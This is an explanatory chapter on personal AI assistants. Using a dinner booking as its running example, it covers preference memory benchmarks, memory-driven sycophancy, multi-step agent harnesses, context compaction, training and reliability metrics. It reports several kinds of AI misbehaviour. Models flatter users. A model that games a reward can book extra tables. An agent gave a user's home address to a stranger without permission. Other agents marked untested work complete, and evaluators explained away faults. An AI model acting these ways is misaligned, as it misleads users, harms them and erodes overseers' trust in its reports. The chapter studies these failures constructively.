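The dinner involves the user's diet, calendar and budget, and perhaps what the assistant knows about the guests. These preferences would have come up in different conversations, months apart. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can combine them.

PERMA follows ten simulated users through more than 800 events in over 20 areas of life, such as films and flights. The users reveal their preferences by asking for things, reacting to suggestions and correcting them, rather than by listing what they like, so a preference emerges in one conversation and becomes more exact in later ones. The researchers inserted requests at three points on each timeline: before any relevant conversation, directly after the last relevant one, and at the end, after many conversations about other subjects.

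Each system was tested in two ways. It had to pick the best of eight ready-made replies, and it also had to write its own reply to a user simulated by a language model. The simulated user was given the true preferences and sent corrections until the reply satisfied them or ten turns had passed. The table gives results for four kinds of memory, all with GPT-4o-mini writing the replies. "RAG" is a plain search through past conversations.

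| Memory | Best option picked, one area | Best option picked, several areas | First reply satisfactory, one area | First reply satisfactory, several areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 70.2% | 68.2% | 46.1% | 20.4% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 65.0% | 47.5% | 28.0% |
| Memobase | 73.3% | 69.4% | 50.4% | 33.1% |
| MemOS | 81.1% | 73.2% | 54.8% | 30.6% |

When a request spanned several areas, scores for picking a reply fell only a little, but the share of satisfactory first replies fell by a third or more. In a multiple-choice question, the right combination of preferences is already among the options, and the model only has to recognise it. An assistant that books a restaurant has to work out the combination itself, so the columns on the right are the better guide to how well it would do.

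One correction from the user helped a lot. On requests across several areas, Memobase satisfied 65.6% of users by the second turn, about twice as many as on the first. When Liu and colleagues doubled the number of retrieved notes from ten to twenty, most of the memory systems did worse, though plain search improved. The models that received the entire history were tested only on multiple-choice questions, where Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.5% on requests across several areas.

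### Constraints, preferences and what the user has just said

Even when the right notes are in the context window, they may conflict with one another or with the request. It helps to separate three kinds of information. A hard constraint rules options out, however attractive they are otherwise. A soft preference makes some options better than others. The current instruction is what the user has asked for this time.

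Hard constraints remove options before the reward function rᵤ(x, a) scores what is left, and the current instruction does the same. Let F be the set of restaurants that have a free table for six on Friday and satisfy both. The assistant should choose

a* = the option in F with the highest rᵤ(x, a)

If F is empty, no amount of scoring will help, and the assistant has to go back to the user.

| Stored note | What the user says now | What the assistant should do |
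|---|---|---|
| Likes quiet Italian restaurants | "Somewhere lively, it's Sam's birthday" | Look for lively places this time and leave the note as it is |
| Is allergic to peanuts | Nothing about food | Exclude places that can't serve a safe meal, and put the allergy on the form |
| Is allergic to peanuts | "Book the satay place" | Point out the conflict before paying |
| Loves steakhouses | "Priya's coming, and she doesn't eat meat" | Pick a steakhouse only if it has a decent main course without meat |

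The current instruction normally outranks a soft preference, because the user knows more about the task at hand than the assistant's memory contains. In one MCP-Persona task, a user asks for meeting materials in a particular note in Obsidian, a note-taking program, but the agent's memory shows that this user most often works in Notion, a rival program. Zhuang and colleagues compare stopping to ask which program to use with proceeding silently. Asking delays a clear request, while proceeding lets the agent finish it. The memory described a habit, and the user had never said that everything must go into Notion.

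An instruction that conflicts with a hard constraint is harder to handle. The user who names the satay restaurant may have forgotten about the peanuts, may have outgrown the allergy, or may plan to eat only plain rice. If the assistant obeys, it could put the user in hospital, and if it quietly books somewhere else, it overrides the user's decision about where to eat. Mentioning the allergy in one sentence before paying is a small interruption by comparison.

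The assistant also has to decide which notes are constraints, since users rarely label them and the wording can be similar, as in "I don't like coriander" and "I can't have coriander". A sensible default is to treat health, religious rules and spending limits as constraints until the user says otherwise, and nearly everything else as a preference. Treating every note as a constraint would soon leave few options. If eight independent notes each exclude 30% of restaurants, only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, remain, which is about three in a neighbourhood with 50 restaurants.

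### Preferences where they don't belong

A preference can be true, current and easy to find but still not suit the task. Someone who enjoys jokes and emojis in chat probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax authorities. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on such messages. They combined ten user profiles with 39 formal situations, such as applying to a bank for a loan, and marked in advance which of the user's style preferences suited each situation.

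Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7% of the preferences that belonged in a message and 86.5% of those that didn't, so it hardly selected among them. GPT-5.2 did best, applying 87.3% of the preferences that belonged and 41.0% of those that didn't. One model explained a tenant's rental history in the voice of a comedian, and another presented a legal dispute as a school newsletter. All ten models could recite the preferences perfectly when asked, so poor recall doesn't explain these errors.

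When Yoon and colleagues used a more explicit prompt that told the models to include only the preferences that suited the task, the share of unsuitable preferences that Gemini 3 Pro applied fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, and it still applied 84.9% of the suitable ones. GPT-5.2's share of unsuitable preferences applied fell by only about half, to 21.5%. Turning on a model's step-by-step reasoning made it apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable.

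Formal letters are an easy case because the conventions are well known. In everyday requests it is harder to tell whether a preference applies, and newer models also struggle with this. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the stored preference and the request stay the same, but the circumstances change so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. When writing their own answers, the eight models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, handled both situations properly in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs and followed the preference both times in 71% to 92%.

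In one PairPref case that Lu and colleagues describe, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market counter with just enough credit for coffee from the urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The same model had picked the urn coffee when it was given ready-made replies to choose from. The strict scoring doesn't count answers that cover both possibilities, such as "choose X if you're alone and Y if you have company". Many users would be happy with such an answer in a chat, but an assistant that has to place the order must pick one option, so the low scores are relevant to agents.

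Memory can also bring in facts that have nothing to do with the request. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,700 questions, with and without four kinds of memory, and scored the answers for irrelevant personal details, repetition and excessive agreement. Every model scored worse with every kind of memory, by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 with no memory, 77.6 with a plain search of past conversations, and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system.

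Part of the problem is that the memory software nearly always returns something. Even for unrelated questions, it returned a batch of loosely similar notes, and the models gave each word of the notes more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Hu and colleagues also found that MemOS, the best of the four at recalling facts from old conversations, was among the worst at leaving them out when they were irrelevant. Allowing the search to return nothing would be a simple improvement, since even the allergy is irrelevant to a question about train times.

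If the notes don't mention a preference, or the model overlooks them, it may guess from what is typical of people like the user. It might, for example, choose a pasta restaurant for an Italian user who can't stand pasta. Feng and colleagues tested for this by including some preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user and others that went against one. GPT-4o-mini, with the full history in its context window, acted more often on the stereotypical preferences. The pattern reversed with dedicated memory systems. Notes can therefore protect a user from stereotyped guesses if they record what that user said and the model reads them.

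### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. It became a public issue in April 2025, when users posted examples of an updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, praising poor ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it, and wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, the company added that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. It also said that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

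Several teams have since tested that last point. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

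| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A short profile usually had a far larger effect than the conversations it was based on. But the profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction accounts for much of the effect. The two exceptions were GPT 5.1, which was steady under both conditions, and Llama 4 Scout, which became more agreeable with any long conversation, including chats that contained nothing about the user.

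The students also rated explanations of political topics by two of the models. Including the conversations in the context window made no difference on average. Explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views, and the shift was then a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counted agreement as inappropriate only when a claim called for correction or qualification, since users are often right. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular invented person. Placing that person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged across the 14 models from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

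Several comparisons narrow down the cause. Another person's profile had little effect on inappropriate agreement. A long series of unrelated science and coding questions lowered it by 1.5 points, so length alone didn't cause the increase. When the same questions came between the profile and the message, the combined increase shrank to 2.4 points. Conversations full of personal detail raised agreement by about two points, even when they came from a different person.

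Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that the effect of personalisation depends on what the user wants from the assistant. They generated pairs of answers from nine models, one with a randomly chosen user profile and one without, and had another model compare them. A result of 50% would mean that the profile made no difference. On requests for personal advice, the answer with a profile was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs, but it accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 26.8%. The models were warmer but also more willing to suggest that the user had misread the situation. In debates, by contrast, after the user had stated an opinion, the answer with a profile was more open to that opinion in 70.4% of pairs.

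In a ten-round argument between two copies of Qwen3 235B, the copy defending a position became more likely to give it up as the rounds went by. Arguments that drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience sped this up, but a profile of the opponent did not.

Kelley and Riedl also used dilemmas from the Reddit forum and found no shift in how the models assigned blame, which seems to contradict the large increases in the students' study. The profiles may explain the difference. Kelley and Riedl drew traits at random and gave no instructions for using them, whereas the students' profiles described real people and came with an instruction to personalise.

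The experiments suggest that memory often makes models more agreeable, especially when a profile fits the question and appears right next to it. The size of the effect varies enormously, and some recent models show almost no effect, which suggests that developers can reduce it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. If the user with the peanut allergy writes "a little satay sauce is fine, isn't it?", the harness should tell the model about the allergy, but there is no reason to add that the user is a confident cook who dislikes fuss.

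### What users may change

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should behave, and both let users change much of that behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its rules by who can override them. Users can change many defaults by asking, and context alone can override some guidelines, including what the assistant knows from the user's history. No user or outside developer can override the top-ranked rules, which cover the most serious harms. The document also tells the model not to change its stance solely to agree with the user.

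Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. Users can ask Claude to swear, to give harsh feedback, or to stop recommending professional help when they discuss personal troubles, provided that nothing suggests they are at risk. Claude must still refuse to help build a weapon capable of mass casualties. Honesty isn't one of the constitution's absolute rules, but Anthropic describes it as close to one and rules out even white lies. Claude can role-play and write one-sided essays because these aren't sincere claims.

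Users control tone, length, format and many default habits, while the developer keeps control over honesty and protection from serious harm. For the dinner, a user could ask for a one-line confirmation, or for three options with prices. They couldn't have the assistant avoid a surcharge for special menus by telling the restaurant that Priya eats meat, because that would be a lie and would leave her hungry.

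There is a good case for giving users more choice within those limits. A default is a company's guess about what suits millions of people, and users live with most of the consequences when it is wrong. Products could address many of the failures in this section by letting users switch memory off for one conversation, mark a note as "always" or "only when I ask", or request more disagreement. Jain and colleagues suggest letting users set the degree of personalisation and see which remembered details shaped an answer. Such controls would make answers more accurate as well as better suited to users' tastes, since the user is often the only person who knows that a preference doesn't apply today.

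The main objection is that some people would choose flattery. A setting such as "always agree with me" would appeal most to the people it could hurt most. Jain and colleagues mention a man who became convinced, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. This is a reason not to let users switch off honesty, but a weak reason not to let them choose how they hear the truth. A user may want to learn that the satay restaurant is dangerous for them in a few blunt words or in a gentle paragraph, and either is fine as long as the assistant tells them before it pays the deposit.

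## Carrying out a task in many steps

An assistant that has the right preferences in its context window still has to book a table at a restaurant. Listings go out of date, restaurants fill up and forms require information nobody mentioned, so much of the work consists of reacting to the results of earlier steps.

### The dinner as a trajectory

The table follows one attempt, and the restaurants in it are invented. The model receives the whole context window at every step, so the second column shows only the text that matters most for the next request.

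| Step | Text that matters | What the model requests | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's message; the note "allergic to peanuts" | Friday's calendar | Free from 7 pm |
| 2 | The free evening | Restaurants with a table for six after 7 pm | Lucia, Osteria Blu, a steakhouse, a satay house |
| 3 | The list; the note "likes quiet Italian restaurants" | Lucia's menu | No peanuts in the kitchen; two main courses without meat |
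| 4 | The menu | A table at Lucia for six at 7 pm | Fully booked |
| 5 | The refusal | Other times at Lucia that evening | 5:15 pm and 9:45 pm |
| 6 | The list from step 2; the allergy note | Osteria Blu's menu | No peanut dishes; the kitchen wants notice of allergies |
| 7 | The menu | A table at Osteria Blu for six at 7:30 pm | Available; $120 deposit, refundable until Thursday |
| 8 | The terms; the allergy note | The booking form, filled in with the allergy | A payment page |
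| 9 | The payment page | Payment of $120 | The harness pauses, the user approves, the payment succeeds |
| 10 | The booking reference | The booking's details | Six people, Friday, 7:30 pm, allergy noted |

The model then writes the user a confirmation, and the loop ends.

The plan fails at step 4 because the search service's list was out of date. The model queries Lucia once more but is offered only 5:15, when the user isn't free, and 9:45, when few people want to start dinner. It then goes back to the list from step 2 and applies the allergy note again. For this to work, the list and the note must still be in the context window, even though both are several steps old.

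Keeping everything in the window has a price, because the model processes the old results again at each step. If every step adds d tokens, the total over n steps is

d + 2d + … + nd = d · n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 5,000 tokens and the model processes all the earlier steps again each time, a ten-step task processes 275,000 tokens in total and a hundred-step task about 25 million. Providers can reuse some of this computation, but long tasks still need far more of it per step than short ones.

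### Planning first or going step by step

A developer can have the model write a plan before it acts, or let it choose each action based on the latest result. Planning helps when early actions restrict later ones, as when a trip's flights determine the hotel dates. It also lets the user correct the plan before the assistant spends any money. But if every step relies on the same detail, such as who is travelling, the rest of the plan becomes useless when that detail changes partway through.

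A plan can avoid this problem by describing the result without dictating the steps. For example, a plan for booking dinner might specify a table for six on Friday after seven, at a restaurant that is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, with a deposit of no more than $120. An engineer at Anthropic took this approach in a harness that builds whole applications. A planner model expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification. It was instructed to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would affect all the later work. When the engineer removed the planner, the model that wrote the code started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

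The same harness originally divided the work into "sprints" of one feature each. The engineer dropped the sprints when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, because the newer model seemed able to keep a long build coherent by itself. Each part of a harness is there because its designer assumed the model couldn't do something alone, and a new model can make that assumption false within months. A current model probably needs no more than a one-line plan to book a dinner.

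### Structured requests or a mouse and screen

In step 7, the model could use either a structured interface or a website made for people. With a structured interface, it sends a date, a time and a party size, and receives "available" and the deposit as labelled values. With a website, the harness sends the model a picture of the page. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain position, and the harness performs it and sends a new picture. Closing a cookie notice, opening the date picker and choosing Friday, the time and the number of guests could take half a dozen such rounds, and a misplaced click could select the following Friday instead.

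A structured request is faster and easier to check, but it requires an interface that someone has already built, and it can do only what that interface allows. A booking interface might have no field for allergies, for example. Using the screen works on nearly any site, including that of a small restaurant that takes bookings only through a web form. It therefore makes sense for an assistant to use a structured interface where one exists and the screen for whatever it leaves out.

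An agent can also combine a browser and a terminal. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, ChatGPT agent's developers said that its tools shared state, like programs on one computer with a common file system. A script in the terminal could therefore use a file that the agent had downloaded with the browser. The product is no longer current, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs people to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks and to a cloud browser for websites.

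Websites can also block agents. Amazon blocked Muse's attempts to shop there, arguing that the agent hadn't identified itself properly, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Getting better at clicking doesn't solve this problem, so the assistant has to find another shop or hand the purchase back to the user.

### One agent or several

A subagent runs its own loop in its own context window and returns a short result. For the dinner, the main agent could start four subagents to read four menus at the same time, which saves time and keeps the menus out of the main agent's context window. OpenAI added this kind of parallel work to GPT-6 Pro in October 2026, and users can open the finished parts to see what each agent did (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

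Each handover can lose information, though. A subagent receives only what the main agent passes on, so the brief "find an Italian place for six" produces suggestions that don't account for the allergy. The main agent receives only the short result, and "menu looks fine" may leave out a line about peanut oil. Subagents that change things can also interfere with each other. If two of them each book a table, the user pays for both, $240 in total. It is usually safer to split the reading among subagents and leave all bookings and payments to one agent.

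The Anthropic engineer gave the same one-sentence request, for a program for making video games, to one model working alone and to a team of three (a planner, a generator that wrote the code and an evaluator that tested it). The lone model's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls, while the team's program produced a game that a person could play. The team's run cost over 20 times as much, an expense that would rarely be justified for an errand with a $120 deposit. This was a single pair of runs, and the team differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show how much the division of labour contributed.

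### Deciding when to stop

The model normally decides when the work is finished, because its message ends the loop. Models are often too generous in this judgement. The Anthropic engineer found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that a separate evaluator was easier to make strict, though it took several rounds of adjustment. Early versions of the evaluator found genuine faults but then explained them away and approved the work.

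It helps to define "finished" before starting. In the engineer's harness, the generator and the evaluator agreed on tests for each sprint before coding began, and one sprint had 27 criteria. The dinner needs about four: a booking reference, six people on Friday, the allergy on the booking, and one payment of $120. At step 8 the form is complete, but the booking reference and the payment are still missing.

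The harness also needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as a maximum number of steps, a deadline and a spending cap. When the assistant reaches one, it should report what it has done and what remains. For example, an assistant booking a restaurant could write, "Lucia is full, Osteria Blu has a table at 7:30, and I haven't paid anything," so that the user can quickly finish the booking.

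### When the work outgrows the window

A modern context window can easily hold a ten-step task, but not three months of wedding planning. Performance also tends to fall before the window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which accuracy dropped by 13.9% to 85% as the context grew, even though all the relevant information was still there. Many harnesses therefore shorten the text well before it reaches the limit.

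The crudest method, truncation, deletes the oldest text. Other methods use a small model to choose which words to keep, or delete the most predictable words. Most products instead use a language model to summarise everything so far, according to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). In this process, called compaction, the agent pauses while the model writes the summary, then continues with the summary in place of the original text. On a very long task this happens repeatedly, and *RECAP* (2026) explains that each new summary condenses the previous one and whatever came after it. If a passing remark had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, it would have a 59% chance of surviving five.

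Compaction loses some kinds of information more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing models with million-token windows to compact early, at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, barely changed their scores on standard tasks. In records of real programming sessions, however, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of a lost specification by rereading the files, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. In the dinner example, compaction would probably keep "book a table for six" but is more likely to drop "don't ring me before five".

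*CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes successful runs, inserts a compaction partway through and tests whether the agent can still finish. Tests of twelve leading models showed that summaries can distort the state of the work as well as omit parts of it. A distortion may be worse than an omission, because if the summary leaves out Lucia, the agent wastes a few steps asking again, but if it changes "tried to book Lucia" to "booked Lucia", six people arrive at a full restaurant. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect such an error from the summary alone, and that a summary also breaks the links between a result, the decision it led to and the action that followed.

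Compaction is one of several ways to carry work forward:

| Method | What carries over | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary, within the same run | Exact wording, prohibitions, reasons for earlier choices |
| Fresh start with a handoff note | The state of the work and the next steps | Anything the note omits |
| Progress files | Decisions and results, word for word | Facts the model never wrote down or doesn't look up again |
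| Saved task state | Booking references, payments, pending approvals | The reasoning; whatever has changed outside since |

A fresh start can help with what engineers call "context anxiety", in which a model wraps up its work too soon as it nears its own estimate of its context window's limit. The Anthropic engineer found the problem so pronounced in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction wasn't enough, and the harness had to clear the window and start a new agent from a handoff note. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so the resets became unnecessary.

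Opinions differ on how much it helps to save information in files. Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness*, a summary of earlier advice from Anthropic, calls a progress file, a feature list and a log of changes more reliable than any compaction strategy, because the information is lossless and always available. However, the agent may not open the files. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a version that saved the complete text to disk before each compaction, and it didn't consistently beat an ordinary summary. The harness shouldn't rely on the model to look up the few things that must never go missing. It can copy the allergy and the user's prohibitions, word for word, into the context window after every compaction.

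Saved state matters most when the software running an agent crashes after an action but before recording it. If this happens just after a payment, the restarted agent may find a completed form but no receipt, and pay again. To prevent this, the software can give the payment an identifier and save it before sending the request. After a restart, it can check with the payment service whether a payment with that identifier went through.

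### Working when nobody is watching

A saved task can run without its user, either on a schedule or in response to an event, such as an email arriving from a certain sender. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the user reviews the trigger, any condition and the instructions before relying on an event-triggered task. Monitoring tasks check repeatedly for a change, can use findings from earlier runs, and stop when they meet a defined end condition.

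If the user preferred Lucia, the assistant could check for a cancellation every hour and stop on Thursday, when the deposit at Osteria Blu is no longer refundable. ChatGPT's paid plans allow hourly checks, while free accounts get one run a day. Event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour in total. If a task reaches an action that requires approval, it pauses until the user responds. A table that becomes free at 2 am may therefore be taken before the user wakes up and approves the booking. That risk is reasonable because the pause prevents the assistant from spending the user's money without approval.

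Background work uses computing power even when it finds nothing. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can count against a user's allowance without producing an update. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Sam Altman said dots were limited to Pro subscribers at first partly because of the computing power they need. OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers on 2 December, after making them more efficient.

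Mistakes also last longer when no one is there to notice them. Sheasha admits that when Meta's staff first gave Muse their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, it "didn't always work out as planned". One precaution is to let an agent gather information freely but not act. TechSpot reports that when dots do research nobody asked for, their tools are read-only, so they can't send messages, change anything in connected apps or control a browser. Any action that follows goes through separate checks. One early tester's dot found an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once he approved.

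The assistant must also decide whether a discovery is worth an interruption. Let p be the chance that the user wants the suggestion, V its value now, W its value if it waits for the next routine update, and c the cost of disturbing the user. Interrupting is worthwhile if

p · (V − W) > c

Suppose a table opens up at Lucia and will be gone in ten minutes. If the assistant has a 50% chance of being right (p = 0.5), V is 20, W is 0 and c is 3, then p(V − W) is 10. This is greater than c, so the assistant should send a message. A new recipe can wait even if the assistant has a 90% chance of being right, because the recipe will be just as useful tomorrow, which makes V − W zero.

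Products have tried both approaches. ChatGPT Pulse, a 2025 feature unrelated to the memory system of the same name, worked in the background and gathered its findings into a daily update, its product lead told Platformer. Since October 2026, dots have also been able to text their users when something may be relevant. The channel also affects c. Google Research's *Sensible Agent*, a 2025 framework for assistants in augmented reality, addresses the problem that spoken commands can be awkward or disruptive around other people. During a meeting, c is low for a silent notification about Lucia and much higher for a voice from the user's glasses.

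### How models learn to do this

A model that has only learned to continue text is poor at long tasks, so developers train it further on trajectories. In supervised training, people or other models first carry out tasks successfully. The model then learns to produce the same action aₜ from the same context cₜ, by minimising

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | cₜ)

where π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated action. The tool results are part of the context, but the model doesn't have to predict them. This teaches the format of tool calls and sensible habits. Its weakness is that smooth demonstrations contain few full restaurants, so a model trained on them may have little idea what to do after step 4. Developers can add demonstrations that go wrong and recover.

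Reinforcement learning lets the model try for itself. Developers build a practice version of a booking site, run the agent on it, and have software inspect the outcome. The check might give a reward of 1 if the site's database contains a table for six on Friday with the allergy noted, and 0 otherwise. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each reward with the group's average:

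Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Training makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and those in the six failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25. No one has to specify the right action at each step, so this method suits tasks that can be done in many acceptable ways.

A single reward at the end of a trajectory credits every action equally, including unnecessary ones in a successful run. *RECAP* describes how this affects compaction, where a summary written at step 40 may cause a failure at step 90, after many other actions and perhaps another compaction. The final reward is therefore a very noisy signal of the summary's quality.

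The reward also covers only what the software checks. If the software doesn't count bookings, the model can reserve tables at three restaurants and still earn the full reward. The persistence that helps at step 4 is dangerous when the model reaches a page the user never authorised. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over concerns about its behaviour. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions.

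OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as purchases, according to the company's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked before every financial transaction but before 91% of relevant actions overall, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate.

Meta's stated aims for Muse are similar to the demands of the dinner. They include using unfamiliar tools without worked examples, handling long contexts, following instructions over many steps while staying alert to hostile text, and coordinating several agents. Meta trained its next series of models, described in *Muse Wonder* (2026), on varied, long-running tasks to help them sustain progress. It wants the model to try other approaches when something blocks it, ask for clarification when needed, and check in before important actions, which it calls "Active Focus".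 Meta also compared scores on the kinds of tasks it had concentrated on in training with scores on other kinds. Muse Wonder Full did better on the other kinds than the trend for an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, would predict. This matters because an assistant will have to use thousands of booking forms that weren't used in training.

In November, Meta released Muse models trained with the help of Muse Wonder. According to the Chinese news report *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本* (杨, 2026), Meta said that forgetting of key information fell by a factor of 2.4 and that completion of everyday tasks rose by 67% when something unexpected happened. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 67% rise could take completion from 30% to 50% or from 54% to 90%.

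### How failures look in a trajectory

When a booking goes wrong, an engineer can read the trajectory backwards from the bad result to the first request that the earlier text didn't justify. Six kinds of failure are typical.

| Failure | In the dinner | What the trajectory shows |
|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | "Dinner for six" becomes dinner at six o'clock | The first search is already wrong, and later steps agree with it |
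| Wrong assumption | The agent books 7 pm without opening the calendar | A request contains a detail with no source in the window |
| Repeated loop | It asks Lucia for 7 pm eleven times | The same request and the same result recur |
| Forgotten constraint | It books the satay house after a compaction | The allergy appears early on, then is missing from the summary or the requests |
| Early stop | It reports success with the deposit unpaid | The last message describes something no result confirms |
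| Doing more than was asked | It emails all five guests | An action that affects others has no basis in the user's instructions |

The repeated loop is the easiest to catch, because ordinary software can compare each request with the previous ones and interrupt after the third identical attempt. It must make an exception for monitoring tasks, which are meant to repeat the same request, for example every hour. A misread goal is much harder to find, because every step may be competent and consistent, and only someone who knows what the user meant can see that the table is for the wrong time.

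An agent may stop early because it mistakes progress from an earlier session for a finished project. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, another summary of Anthropic's advice, describes agents that did this when they started a new session, and others that marked features as complete without testing them from end to end. Agents that attempted everything at once could use up the context window and leave half-written code with no notes for the next session. Their trajectories show many started items and few finished ones.

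An assistant that does more than it was asked can harm people directly. TechSpot reports that, without permission, Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person over. Sellers often have to give buyers an address, so this step could look like a normal part of a sale unless somebody checked whether the user had agreed to it.

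## Measuring whether tasks are finished reliably

A single mistake, such as failing to check a calendar or sending an address to a stranger, can spoil an otherwise successful task. Longer tasks give an assistant more chances to make one, so an error rate that looks tiny for one step can be serious over fifty steps.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that one failure ruins the task, and that the steps don't affect one another. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability

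P(task) = pⁿ

An assistant that gets 98% of steps right finishes 82% of ten-step tasks but only 36% of fifty-step tasks. To finish 95% of fifty-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

This is too gloomy for an assistant that notices its mistakes. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the assistant catches and repairs. Then

P(task) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

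If an assistant makes an error on 2% of steps and repairs 80% of those errors, only 0.4% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and it finishes about 82% of fifty-step tasks. Without repairs, it would need an error rate of 0.4% to do as well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps, which is consistent with this calculation.

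Both formulas assume that errors are independent, so an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real tasks break this assumption, which sometimes raises the completion rate. Some tasks are much easier than others, so errors tend to be concentrated in the hard ones. If half of all fifty-step tasks are so easy that every step succeeds, and each step in the other half succeeds 96% of the time, the average is still 98% per step, but the assistant finishes 56% of the tasks instead of 36%.

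In other cases the formulas overestimate how often an assistant will finish a task. If the assistant mistakes the date early on, the wrong date stays in the context window and later steps build on it. Some errors are also much harder to repair than others. The assistant can redo a misspelt search in seconds, but it may never recover a deposit paid to the wrong restaurant. An 80% repair rate is not reassuring if the other 20% of errors are mistaken payments. The formulas explain why long tasks are difficult, but developers have to run whole tasks to find out how often an assistant finishes them.

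### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The simplest measure, often written pass@1, is the share of tasks that an assistant completes on a single attempt. By repeating each task, testers can also estimate pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

If a user can choose the best of eight drafts of a birthday speech, pass@8 is a reasonable measure, because only one attempt has to succeed. A user who has the assistant book dinner every Friday for eight weeks needs all eight bookings to succeed, which is what pass^8 measures. Extra attempts don't help much with bookings, because a failed attempt may leave a reservation that somebody has to cancel. HabitusMem's VitaBench results were pass^4 scores, which required success in all four attempts.

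Suppose testers run a task n times and count c successes. They can estimate both measures by asking what would have happened with every possible choice of k runs from the n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the assistant books the dinner correctly in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them include only successful runs. The estimated pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or 33%, while pass@4 is 100%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average when there are few runs.

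To score a whole benchmark, testers average these estimates over its tasks. Two assistants with the same average on single attempts can then differ enormously:

| How the failures are spread | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, and the tenth always fails | 90% | 90% | 90% |

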